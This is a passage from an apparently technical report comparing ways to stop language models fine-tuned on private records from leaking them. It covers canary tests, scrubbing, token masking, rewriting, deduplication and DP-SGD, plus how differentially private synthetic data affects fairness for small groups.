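Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial patient records with Synthea, a program that simulates medical histories, so the models they tested had almost certainly never seen them. They added 100 canaries, each a record for an invented patient whose medication list ended with an invented drug, such as Mabsartinib. The drug's name was the secret. They split the canaries into five groups of twenty and included each canary 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group. Canaries made up nearly a third of the resulting 7,340 training records.

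The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and the larger gpt-oss-20b, in six ways. Direct fine-tuning used the unaltered records. PII scrubbing first replaced names, addresses and similar identifiers with placeholders. Goldfish, a form of token masking, kept the records but excluded about a quarter of their tokens from the training loss. DP-SGD trained on the real records at ε = 8, with one record as the privacy unit. For plain rewriting, another model paraphrased every record and kept all the medical facts. For privacy-aware rewriting, the researchers instructed that model to replace any detail unusual enough to help identify the patient with a plausible invented one, and to leave common clinical information unchanged.

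To measure leakage, they prompted each trained model with a canary record cut off just before the drug's name, then ranked the correct name against 6,300 other invented names. They converted the ranks into exposure, the score from *The Secret Sharer*, which here ranges from 0 to 12.6 bits and averages about 1.4 for random guessing. The table also gives the share of canaries whose correct name ranked first.

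| Method | Exposure, Qwen | Exposure, gpt-oss | Ranked first, Qwen | Ranked first, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 12.2 | 11.0 | 86% | 73% |
| PII scrubbing | 12.2 | 10.8 | 87% | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.4 | 8.9 | 53% | 37% |
| Rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.9 | 4.9 | 30% | 7% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 12% | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.9 | 4.0 | 24% | 6% |
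| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 5% | 1% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference. The test is hard on scrubbers because they are designed to remove names and numbers, not mentions of a drug. But a scrubber also wouldn't remove Bob's operation, which he wants to keep private. In the one record that Zhao and colleagues print in full, the scrubbed version still includes details that together fit very few people: the patient's date of birth, a heart bypass at the age of 29 or earlier, a miscarriage and a criminal record.

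Zhao and colleagues also report how often a model would write the secret drug name when given the rest of the record. After direct fine-tuning, Qwen did so 16% of the time for canaries that appeared once and 99% for those that appeared 64 times. For gpt-oss, the figures were about once in 37,000 attempts and 69%. They did not test deduplication, but it would have left one copy of each canary, so the single-copy figures roughly indicate how well it could work here. By that estimate, it would nearly solve the problem for gpt-oss, but Qwen would still reveal the secret in about one attempt in six.

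With DP-SGD, the chance stayed below one in a hundred billion regardless of the number of copies, about the same as for a model that had never seen the records. This is far better than the theoretical guarantee, since group privacy gives only ε = 512 for a secret with 64 copies.

Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 looks almost as good on average, but it failed seriously for a few canaries. On Qwen, the real drug name ranked first for five of the 100 canaries, and those five account for about three quarters of the gap in average exposure between this method and a model with no fine-tuning. In the group with 16 copies, the model would write the most exposed canary's drug name 0.5% of the time and the next most exposed one about once in a hundred billion attempts.

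A rewriter handles each copy of a record separately, so duplicates give it more chances to miss a secret. If it missed a secret in 1% of copies, the secret would have a 47% chance of remaining in at least one of 64 copies. The clinic could reduce this risk by removing duplicates before rewriting.

### What the models learned

Zhao and colleagues measured capability by how well a model predicted whole records it had not seen and how well it predicted the last drug in a record's list. Direct fine-tuning did best on both models. Goldfish also ranked high, the rewriting methods ranked in the middle, and DP-SGD ranked below most of the other trained models. The paper shows the scores only in charts, but it describes the gap between privacy-aware rewriting and direct fine-tuning as small.

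The DP model may have done badly partly because it was barely trained. According to the paper's settings, every model went through the records twice at the same learning rate. That takes about 3,670 updates in batches of four, but the DP run used batches averaging 512 records, so it would have had only about 29. Tan and colleagues used 2,000 updates for their private generators. With so few updates, a model will learn little from the records and so leak little about them, which means the comparison probably makes DP look safer and less capable than a well-tuned run would. The corpus is also smaller than the 10,000 records that Ponomareva and colleagues recommend for private fine-tuning.

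This test also used DP-SGD on real records, not DP synthetic data. Generating a synthetic corpus adds another step where knowledge can be lost, although on ContinuousBench most of the loss came from private training itself.

Models learned more from privacy-aware rewrites than from plain ones, even though the privacy-aware versions contain invented facts. Differences in layout may explain this. In the printed examples, GPT-5.5's plain paraphrase changed the layout of the record, while its privacy-aware version kept short labelled lists much like the original's. The capability tests use records in the original layout, so a model scores better if it has learned that layout. Zhao and colleagues raise a similar concern about another of their methods.

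Neither capability test measures whether a model learned new medical facts, and privacy-aware rewriting is likely to do badly at teaching them. In the paper's own illustration, the rewriter replaces Mabsartinib with imatinib, an existing cancer drug. This counts as a success because Mabsartinib is the secret, but a clinic that wants to teach a model about a new drug needs to keep the drug's name. A rewriter that processes one email at a time has no information about whether an unfamiliar drug appears in one patient's email or in hundreds. A DP method can in principle distinguish these cases, because it combines information from the whole corpus.

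The rewriters also changed facts that were not rare. In the printed record, GPT-5.5 replaced the patient's bypass operation with a less invasive procedure to widen an artery. Qwen3.5-4B listed an ectopic pregnancy and a "vesicular birth defect" where the original listed a miscarriage. A model trained on thousands of such records could learn false associations between conditions and treatments.

### How much the rewriter matters

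Exposure scores overstate how well plain rewriting protects privacy. In the printed example, GPT-5.5's paraphrase kept the patient's name, address, social security number and secret drug. The exposure test starts from the original wording, which the downstream model was never trained on, so it can miss facts that the model would reveal if asked in different words.

Wei and colleagues found direct evidence of this problem when they trained some of their Hubble models on many paraphrases of each invented biography instead of exact copies. Given only a person's name, an attacker could still recover personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, this attack worked better on the larger paraphrase-trained model than on the one trained on exact copies. Seeing a fact worded in different ways seems to teach a model the fact itself rather than a particular sentence.

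Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked their models direct questions, such as which medication starting with M a named patient took. Across all methods, the results of the two kinds of test mostly agreed. But among the methods that leaked most in the exact-wording test, the correlation between the two fell to 0.39 for Qwen and 0.05 for gpt-oss. An auditor who uses only one of these tests could misjudge which of two leaky methods is worse.

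A stronger rewriter gave better privacy. With the same privacy-aware instructions, GPT-5.5 left 5% of secrets ranked first on Qwen, while the small Qwen3.5-4B left 24%. Newer versions of GPT-5 also protected secrets better than older ones. But GPT-5.5 is a commercial service, so the clinic would have to send every real email to another company to use it. A small model on the clinic's own computers would avoid this but leave more secrets in the text.

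Other attempts to improve rewriting brought little improvement. Letting the rewriter reason before answering generally helped, but additional reasoning did not reliably help more. Five different paraphrases of each record, used once each, were no better than one paraphrase used five times.

Zhao and colleagues also tried summarising each record and then expanding the summary into a new one. They hoped that a summary would drop identifying details and keep the clinical information. Compared with privacy-aware rewriting alone, the extra step gave similar or lower capability, and its effect on leakage differed from model to model. It also gave weak rewriters more opportunity to invent details. When Qwen3.5-4B summarised and expanded the printed record, it added lung cancer, kidney failure and jury duty.

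The clinic could use another model to check the rewrites for leaks before training. GPT-5.6 compared rewrites with their originals and scored them for privacy, and these scores correlated at 0.89 with the results of the exact-wording test. Its quality scores were misleading, correlating at −0.64 with measured capability, so the clinic would still have to train a model to find out whether the text was useful.

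A generator trained without DP can also leak text from its training records, just as paraphrasing records one by one can. In *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025), researchers planted five canaries 100 times each in a set of clinical notes. Without DP, three of the five reappeared in the synthetic notes.

### Deduplication

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. When models trained on such data wrote unprompted, over 1% of their output was copied word for word from the training data. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps. Of the options compared here, only deduplication has evidence that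 it improves the model as well as protecting the data.

Kandpal and colleagues generated a million texts each from two of these models. The one trained on deduplicated data reproduced about a twentieth as much of its training text as the other. Deduplication also weakened two of their three membership tests, but the third, which compares the model's predictions with those of a second model, worked almost as well as before.

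In one study, training twice as long roughly tripled the rate at which a model reproduced training text. Developers often make several passes over a small corpus when fine-tuning, so the model trains on each record more than once even after deduplication.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested the same family of models and found that deduplication reduced memorization of passages that had occurred up to about 100 times, but not of those that had occurred more often. This is probably because the deduplication program missed some near-copies, and a passage with hundreds of exact copies tends to have many near-copies too.

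In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured the effect of near-copies by planting 100-token canaries, along with altered versions, in the training data of four models. They then calculated how many exact copies would have made each canary equally easy to detect. A version with 10 random tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with 50 replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. A version with one random token inserted after every 20 counted as 0.83.

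A common deduplication rule removes any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. A near-copy of a 100-token passage can avoid removal with only two changed tokens, a third and two thirds of the way through, because no unchanged run is then longer than about 33 tokens. Shilov and colleagues looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. For passages with about 1,000 exact copies each, an average of 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits would remain after applying the 50-token rule. Each near-copy has more than 0.3 times the effect of an exact copy, so if their effects simply add up, the 2,500 are equivalent to at least 750 exact copies. Passages with far fewer exact copies probably have fewer near-copies too.

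Paraphrases contributed less to memorisation, between 0.13 and 0.34 times as much as an exact copy. They contributed more when they shared more wording with the original, so Shilov and colleagues concluded that their models mostly memorised particular tokens rather than meaning, but warned that larger models might behave differently. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If so, the clinic will have to look for emails that say the same thing in different words, which is harder than finding exact copies and risks deleting useful variety.

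The Hubble models show that memorisation depends on when a secret appears in training as well as how often. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of pretraining, the finished model had not memorised them. Texts inserted only during the last quarter were easier to recover than texts spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training and diluting it in a larger corpus.

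If the clinic fine-tunes a finished model on its emails, it can neither put them early in training nor dilute them with other data. This may be why Qwen output so many secrets that appeared only once in the medical records test, while Kandpal and colleagues found that models trained on web text very rarely reproduce a passage that appeared once in their training data. But if the emails came early, the model might forget what they say about the drug along with Bob's operation.

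### Filtering

Research on language models has cast doubt on scrubbing for several years. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Nils Lukas and others, *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, for the finding that removing identifiers reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but does not necessarily end it.

The scrubber in the medical records test was OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free model small enough to run on a laptop. It marks eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, dates, web addresses, account numbers, and passwords or other credentials. It does not mark diagnoses, operations or drugs. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) describe it as one layer of protection and warn against treating its output as anonymous.

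On a large set of artificial documents, the filter found 98% of the tokens that belonged to personal details. On SPY, a set of invented medical consultations and legal questions, it found 79.5%, and only 41% of what it marked was personal according to SPY's labels. The 41% is low partly because SPY labels only details about the person asking the question, while the filter also marks other people's. The missed details are more worrying. If the clinic's emails contained 50,000 tokens of personal details, the filter would miss about 1,000 at the 98% rate and about 10,000 at the 79.5% rate.

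Training the filter on a tenth of SPY's examples raised its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, from 55% to 96%. The clinic could train the filter on its own emails too, but somebody would have to read and label some of them first.

The filter also relies heavily on nearby words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase like "This is my home landline number" came before them, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% with no phrase. It found only 41% of addresses even when such a phrase came first. Patients often write personal details in unexpected ways, and the filter found about two thirds of these details when digits were spelled out as words. It is also more likely to miss names that follow conventions uncommon in its training data.

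*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports a separate evaluation on 32 benchmarks. The filter did best on structured artificial text, while GPT-4o, an older general-purpose OpenAI model, did better on medical, legal and financial text. A general-purpose model may therefore be better at removing personal details from the clinic's emails, if the clinic can use one without sending them elsewhere. Email addresses were the easiest details to detect, and people's names were the hardest.

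Scrubbing works better in combination with other protections. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) compared several ways of removing personal details from medical text. Some added DP noise directly to the words of each note, which is a different technique from making DP synthetic data. Measured leakage stayed below 10% only when a language model removed identifiers before DP noise was added. Most of the remaining leakage consisted of indirect clues to a person's identity.

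*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared ways to stop a model from memorising personal details. Models fine-tuned with DP revealed none when they always chose the most likely next token, although some of their text was repetitive. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out leaks when an attacker samples less likely tokens.

Scrubbing names does nothing useful for copyrighted text, but filtering out whole works can be very effective. A developer who never copies a novel avoids any claim over copying it, and DP cannot provide that protection. The model learns nothing from the novel itself, though it may still learn from quotations and reviews elsewhere in the corpus.

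### Token masking

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Goldfish, a method that gives the model every token of a training text as input but doesn't train it to predict some of them, for example one in four. If the model later starts to reproduce the text, it has to predict those tokens without having been trained on them, and one wrong prediction usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

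A repeated passage needs the same gaps in every copy, or the model would learn from one copy what is missing from another. Hans and colleagues therefore choose the gaps with a formula based on the preceding tokens. This works even when documents containing the passage have different headings, but a small change in wording can move the gaps.

If a model predicts each memorised token with a probability of 99.9% and each gap with 95%, it would reproduce a 256-token passage correctly 77% of the time without gaps, but only about 1% of the time with a gap at every third token. For a 16-token passage, the figures are 98% and 75%, so gaps give short passages little protection.

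Hans and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none when one token in four was masked. With masking, the model must process about a third more text to train on the same number of tokens. The developers of the Apertus language models used a version of this method in pretraining, and *Apertus* (2025) reports that it reduced word-for-word memorisation in test models with up to eight billion weights.

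It did much worse on the invented drug names, probably because they are only a few tokens long. With one token in four masked, a three-token name has a 42% chance of containing no masked tokens, and a four-token name has a 32% chance. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that Qwen's chance of writing the drug name levelled off at between 30% and 40%, however many copies it saw. Even when part of the name is masked, the other tokens may be enough to pick it out from a list, which would explain why 53% of the names still ranked first.

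Goldfish also fails to hide which passages a model was trained on. In one test by Hans and colleagues, an attacker could identify well over 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand passages from outside the training data. The method therefore suits a publisher worried about long quotations better than a clinic worried about revealing diagnoses, though it would not stop a model from retelling a novel's plot in new words.

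A developer can target masking more precisely at personal details that have a recognisable form. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) masked email addresses in the training data and cut the number that attackers could extract by about 80%. This balanced privacy and usefulness better than deduplication did, but took more computing time.

### The options compared

The exposure figures in the table below are averages for Qwen from the test by Zhao and colleagues, where direct fine-tuning scored 12.2 bits and no fine-tuning scored 1.5. The copyright column covers what a model might reproduce. Every option except leaving a work out still requires the developer to copy it, and DP's protection of a copyrighted work depends on a golden dataset.

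| Option | Guarantee | Measured leakage | Lost capability | Cost | Effect on copyrighted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | None | Not in this test; 10 to 20 times less copied text in older models | None, and sometimes a gain | Low | Fewer long copies, but near-copies remain |
| PII scrubbing | None | 12.2 bits for a secret that is not an identifier | Some context, if it removes too much | Low, plus labelling | Almost none |
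| Leaving out whole works | None for quotations elsewhere | Not in this test | Everything found only in those works | Low, if the works are easy to identify | Strong, and avoids copying them |
| Token masking | None | 10.4 bits | Little | About a third more training | Far fewer long copies; plots unprotected |
| Plain rewriting | None | 6.9 to 7.9 bits, probably too low | Moderate | One model response per record | New wording, same plot and structure |
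| Privacy-aware rewriting | None | 2.2 to 6.9 bits, with a few complete failures | Little in this test, but it replaces rare facts | One model response per record, ideally from a strong model | New wording, mostly the same plot and structure |
| DP-SGD on real records | Yes, for one model | 1.7 bits at ε = 8 | Large in this test, perhaps from too little training | High | Limits the influence of each copy |
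| DP synthetic data | Yes, for every model trained on it | Not in this test; none detected in an earlier audit at ε = 8 | Small for simple sorting, large for new facts | High, but only once | Limits the influence of each copy |

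## Measurements of fairness between groups

The comparisons so far average over everyone in a corpus. A method that does well on average can still fail a small group, such as patients with a rare disease or people who write in a minority dialect. Researchers have measured this many times for tabular data but rarely for text.

### Why small groups can lose more

Suppose the clinic has 10,000 patients from one ethnic group and 100 from another, and publishes a count of each with added noise that has a standard deviation of 20. Both counts need the same amount of noise, because in each it has to hide the presence of one person. Each published count will typically be within 20 of the true number, which is an error of up to 0.2% for the larger group and up to 20% for the smaller one.

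Suppose 3% of each group report memory problems on a drug, which is 300 people in the large group and 3 in the small one. With the same noise, the clinic would estimate a rate of roughly 2.8% to 3.2% for the large group. For the small group, the noisy count would typically fall between −17 and 23. If a program replaces negative counts with zero, it will report nine or ten cases in the small group on average, more than three times the true number.

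Small groups are harder to measure even without DP, because sampling error is larger in small samples. But the error from DP noise grows faster as groups get smaller. At a true rate of 3%, the sampling error is about 1.7 percentage points for 100 patients and 0.17 for 10,000, a factor of ten. The error from the DP noise is 20 points for 100 patients and 0.2 for 10,000, a factor of a hundred.

Something similar happens when the clinic fine-tunes a generator with DP-SGD. If each patient has written one email, a batch of 4,096 will contain about 41 from the small group. Clipping limits how far each email can move the weights, so these 41 can move them only about a hundredth as far as the rest of the batch can, with the same noise added. Clipping probably reduces the influence of emails in an unfamiliar dialect even further.

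### Fairness measures

Whether a classifier is fair depends on the measure. Suppose a program flags emails that need an urgent call:

| | Group of 10,000 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent emails | 1,000 | 10 |
| Urgent emails flagged | 900 | 6 |
| Other emails flagged | 900 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 6.7% |
| Share of all emails flagged | 18% | 12% |
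| Share of flagged emails that are urgent | 50% | 50% |

The accuracy gap is zero, but the program misses four in ten urgent emails from the small group and only one in ten from the large group. Researchers call this 30-point difference in true-positive rates the equal opportunity difference. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal false-positive rates. Statistical parity compares the share of each group's emails that the program flags, and these shares differ by six points. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) also lists a measure of how often the program's answers are right. By that measure, the flags are equally reliable for both groups.

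All of these describe the finished classifier, which may have been unfair before anyone introduced synthetic data. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, isolate the effect of the synthetic data. Let $u_k$ be the usefulness of a dataset for group $k$, for instance the accuracy for that group of a classifier trained on it. A generator has no disparate impact, up to a tolerance $\tau$, if for every two groups $k$ and $s$

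$$\left|\left[u_k(\text{synthetic}) - u_k(\text{real})\right] - \left[u_s(\text{synthetic}) - u_s(\text{real})\right]\right| \le \tau$$

If both groups lose two points of accuracy, the generator passes, even if one group was ten points behind to begin with.

### Early studies of images and tables

*Can You Fake It Until You Make It?* (Cheng, Suriyakumar et al., 2021) studied classifiers trained on DP synthetic images. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) reports that these classifiers could be much less accurate and depended more on the majority group, but that the usual measures of unfairness did not get worse. Cheng and colleagues tested only one generator, and only on balanced synthetic datasets.

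Ganev and colleagues compared three generators, mostly on tables, with ε from 0.01 to 100 and without DP. One table, Adult, comes from the 1994 US census and records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Another covers about 50,000 hospital stays in Texas.

The generators distorted group sizes in different ways. PrivBayes, which adds noise to counts and then draws rows to fit them, made minorities larger than in the real data. PATE-GAN, a neural network that learns from the noisy votes of other networks, made them smaller. DP-WGAN, a neural network trained with DP-SGD, had mixed effects. Ganev and colleagues call it the Robin Hood effect when minorities grow and the Matthew effect when they shrink, after the Gospel passage in which those who have much receive more. They trace the Robin Hood effect to PrivBayes replacing negative counts with zero, as in the example of the memory problems.

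When one sex made up less than 10% of the Adult records or less than 25% of the Texas records, PATE-GAN produced hardly any records for that sex at most values of ε. At ε of 0.1 or below, it also created a link between sex and the outcome, although the researchers had balanced the real data so that there was none.

Classifiers trained on the synthetic data usually lost more accuracy on the smaller group, whether the generator had increased or reduced that group's share of the records. A larger share did not prevent the loss, probably because the added records contained little real information.

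The damage grew as groups became more unequal in size. Ganev and colleagues also trained classifiers with DP on the real Adult data. With equal numbers of men and women, women lost more accuracy than men only when ε was 0.1 or lower. When women made up 5% of the records, they also lost more at ε = 10, and at 1% they lost more even at ε = 100. Of the classifiers trained on synthetic data, those trained on PrivBayes data followed this pattern most closely.

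Other studies found that stronger privacy doesn't always increase unfairness. *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2021) reported that accuracy fell as privacy increased for every generator tested, but bias did not necessarily rise. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) found that three of four generators frequently made classifiers less fair, which tended to happen when minorities made up a smaller share of the synthetic data than of the real data. Rebalancing the real data before generating synthetic data helped, though the privacy calculation has to include that step.

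The fourth generator, MST, came close to the fairness and accuracy of real data without rebalancing. MST measures noisy counts for selected combinations of columns and fits a simple statistical model to them. Pereira's group also favoured generators of this kind over neural networks in a later study, *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (2023).

### How much of the gap comes from DP

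Andrey and colleagues tested whether DP is the main cause of these gaps. They first built artificial tables with six yes-or-no columns and 40,000 rows. When one group made up 10% of the rows, generators reproduced it less faithfully, even without DP. When the groups were the same size but one had more complicated relationships between its columns, the simplest generators did worse on that group because they could not represent those relationships. Results were worst for a group that was both smaller and more complicated.

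They then used about 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, with roughly ten times as many white people as black people. The table gives two measures for MST and for AIM, a newer and more flexible generator of the same kind. Distance is how far the synthetic data are from the real data for pairs of columns, from 0 (identical) to 100. AUC lost is the drop in an income classifier's AUC, in hundredths, when it trains on synthetic instead of real data.

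| Generator and measure | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1: distance | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| AIM, no DP: distance | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| MST, ε = 1: distance | 7.9 | 7.2 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| AIM, ε = 1: AUC lost | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| AIM, no DP: AUC lost | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| MST, ε = 1: AUC lost | 7.9 | 10.4 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

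The synthetic data were much less faithful for black people, but this was also true without DP. The version of AIM without DP chooses its measurements differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, but it does show that large gaps can arise without noise. A developer who blames DP for the whole gap and raises ε to close it may weaken privacy without narrowing the gap much.

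Which group fares worse can also depend on which of the two measures is used. MST's distances were about twice as large for black people as for white people, but its classifiers lost more performance for women than for men, and these losses hardly differed by race. A developer therefore has to measure fairness on the task the data will be used for.

Andrey and colleagues trained a separate generator for each group, so that the majority could not determine the structure of the whole model. Because the groups do not overlap, this does not increase the total privacy loss. At ε = 10, separate generators nearly halved AIM's distances for black men and women, from about 8 to about 4.5. At ε = 1, they barely changed the distances, and black women's loss of AUC rose from 1.9 to 2.7.

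Separate generators each have to learn from scratch what the groups have in common, such as the link between education and income, and those for small groups have few records to learn from. With MST, using separate generators raised black men's loss of AUC at ε = 1 from 8.0 to 16.7, and the loss was about as large without DP.

### Repairs for unfair classifiers

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and correct the classifier. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) tested eight standard corrections on data from AIM, at values of ε from 0.05 to 20. The tests used two tables of census data, one of data on criminal defendants, and one of artificial data with built-in bias.

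| Stage | Repair | Effect on gaps | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing | Reliable, mainly for statistical parity | Noticeable |
| Before training | Disparate Impact Remover | Very little | Little, but no benefit in return |
| Before training | Learning Fair Representations | Often nearly closed them | Large, with occasional failures to train |
| During training | Exponentiated Gradient Reduction | Moderate | Small |
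| During training | Grid Search Reduction | Almost none | Small |
| After training | Reject Option Classification | Large | Moderate |
| After training | Equalized Odds Post-Processing | Large | Small to moderate |
| After training | Calibrated Equalized Odds | Differed between datasets | Often small |

The two most reliable repairs change the classifier's answers after training. Reject Option Classification reverses some decisions where the classifier was unsure, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Equalized Odds Post-Processing calculates how often to change each group's answers at random so that the groups' error rates match. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that these repairs work better because they use the predictions directly, while the others learn a correction from noisy data.

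Across about 21,000 paired comparisons, the repairs narrowed the gap between groups in true-positive rates by 12 percentage points on average and the gap in positive predictions by 9. The gap in accuracy widened by 2 points. The comparisons reuse the same four datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 21,000 independent comparisons would be, but the pattern held for three kinds of classifier.

Equalizing error rates can make results worse for the larger group. In the urgent-email example, the repair cannot improve the program's yes-or-no answers for the small group. It could raise that group's true-positive rate to 90% by flagging additional emails at random, but it would then also flag about 77% of the group's non-urgent emails. Otherwise, it has to equalize the rates by missing more urgent emails from the large group.

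These repairs also need some records with known outcomes to set the correction. In the main experiments, the researchers used real records that the DP guarantee did not cover. The repairs ranked the same when the researchers used DP synthetic records instead. A more serious obstacle for the clinic is that the program would have to know which group each patient belongs to when it reads their email. The repairs also correct only yes-or-no decisions, so they can't be used for a model that answers questions or writes text.

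### Evidence from language models

Ramesh, Bauer and colleagues (2024) ran the main study of text, *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains*. They used DP at ε = 8 to fine-tune a generator with 1.3 billion weights on about 44,000 notes from a Boston hospital. They then trained a classifier on the generator's synthetic notes to recognise the ten most common diagnoses in real notes. For comparison, they produced notes without DP, both with the same generator and by showing examples to a model with seven billion weights.

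Fairness was measured in two ways. The first is the sum of the differences between each group's rate of missed diagnoses and the overall rate. The second, the equalised-odds gap, is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between the best-served and worst-served groups. A perfect score on either measure is zero.

| Training notes | Race: missed diagnoses | Race: equalised odds | Sex: missed diagnoses | Sex: equalised odds |
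|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic, no DP | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic, ε = 8 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Synthetic from examples, no DP | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With DP, the classifier recognised diagnoses 30 percentage points more often in the best-served racial group than in the worst-served one, compared with 20 points after training on real notes. False alarm rates differed little between groups. The gap between the sexes barely changed. That would be expected if group size matters, since neither sex is likely to be a small minority among the patients.

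The generator received each patient's ethnicity and sex in its prompt, in the same proportions as in the real data, so minorities did not disappear from the synthetic corpus as they had with PATE-GAN. The synthetic notes for minority patients must instead have been less useful for training. DP was not the only possible cause, because notes made from examples without DP produced almost as large a gap.

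In the same experiment, performance appears to have fallen more for rarer diagnoses, although Ramesh and colleagues did not report them separately. An F1 score that counts every diagnosis equally fell from 0.67 with real notes to 0.40 at ε = 8, while one that gives common diagnoses more weight fell only from 0.70 to 0.54. With just the three most common diagnoses, the two scores fell by 0.05 and 0.04.

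These results come from one corpus, one DP generator and one value of ε. Ramesh and colleagues publish the gaps only as totals, so we can't tell which groups fared worse. Some groups had as few as about a hundred test notes, so their rates of missed diagnoses are imprecise. The researchers also studied notes by child-welfare caseworkers, but could not measure fairness there because each note concerns several people, who may belong to different groups. The clinic would have the same difficulty with an email in which a daughter describes her father's illness.

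*SynthTextEval* (2025) is a toolkit that calculates these fairness measures for models trained on synthetic text. But the expectation that DP text will serve speakers of minority dialects badly is still an inference, because the studies behind it didn't measure dialects. It is based on the results for tables, the loss of rare facts in ContinuousBench, and the finding in *SynBench* that DP text gets worse as the private data differ more from the generator's pretraining data.

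### Filters and name detectors

Alternatives to DP also affect groups unequally. The makers of the web corpus C4 removed every page that contained a word on a list of banned words. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this removed about 42% of the pages written in African American English but about 6% of those in white-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Models trained on the filtered corpus therefore learn from less text by and about these groups, and the filtering does not protect anyone's privacy.

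A name detector can also fail by leaving some people's names in the text. In 2022, Mansfield and colleagues put names from different groups into customer-service messages and ran three systems that mask personal details. All three made more mistakes with some groups' names than others', and error rates were highest for names associated with Black people and with Asian and Pacific Islander people. OpenAI's newer Privacy Filter has a similar weakness.

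DP limits the influence of every record by the same ε, so its privacy guarantee is the same whatever a person's name or dialect, but the result is more useful to some groups than to others. A name detector also protects some groups better than others. Privacy-aware rewriting could have both problems, because it could miss an unfamiliar name or change the mention of a disease that is common only in one minority. The comparison of rewriting methods by Zhao and colleagues did not measure either problem.

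### The people most exposed by real data

The patients whom DP represents worst are often those most at risk if the clinic trains on the real emails. Only three people in the small group report memory problems, so a model can learn little about them except from their own messages. Someone who knows the group could also guess who they are. Ganev and colleagues cite Vitaly Feldman, who formalised the idea that accurate classifiers have to memorise some of their training data. DP is designed to limit this memorisation.

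Few researchers have measured this exposure by group. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tests attacks on particular groups of records, such as those with rare labels, instead of averaging over a whole corpus. Ramesh and colleagues found some real names from the child-welfare notes in their DP text, but they did not compare groups. Some of those names may also have been phantom disclosures. Their canaries are better evidence that DP helped. An email address planted 100 times in the hospital notes ranked first among 10,000 candidates without DP and 1,410th with it.

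The clinic cannot avoid the choice by using public text, because that may represent small groups even worse. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of speech recorded by paid contractors, which is more uniform and careful than what real users say to an assistant. This is one reason to use private data.

The clinic should test the finished program on real emails from each group before relying on synthetic emails, because Pereira and colleagues found that tests on synthetic data can give inaccurate estimates of how a model will perform in use. Even that test may be inconclusive for the small group, because with ten urgent emails, a measured true-positive rate of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

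Training on the small group's real emails, with their permission, could improve accuracy for them, but it would put the greatest risk on the patients who are easiest to identify. Pooling data with other clinics would be better. With 2,000 patients from the group instead of 100, the same noise of ±20 would be an error of 1% instead of 20%.

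## Deployed systems and what regulators accept

Google and Apple have both used differential privacy (DP) to learn from their users' data, but much of this work, such as training models on people's phones, does not involve DP synthetic data. Companies also make synthetic text with public models, without using any private records. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has used all of these approaches, so "Gboard's synthetic data" can mean text with no connection to its users or text that Google selected to resemble what they type.

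### Synthetic text from public models

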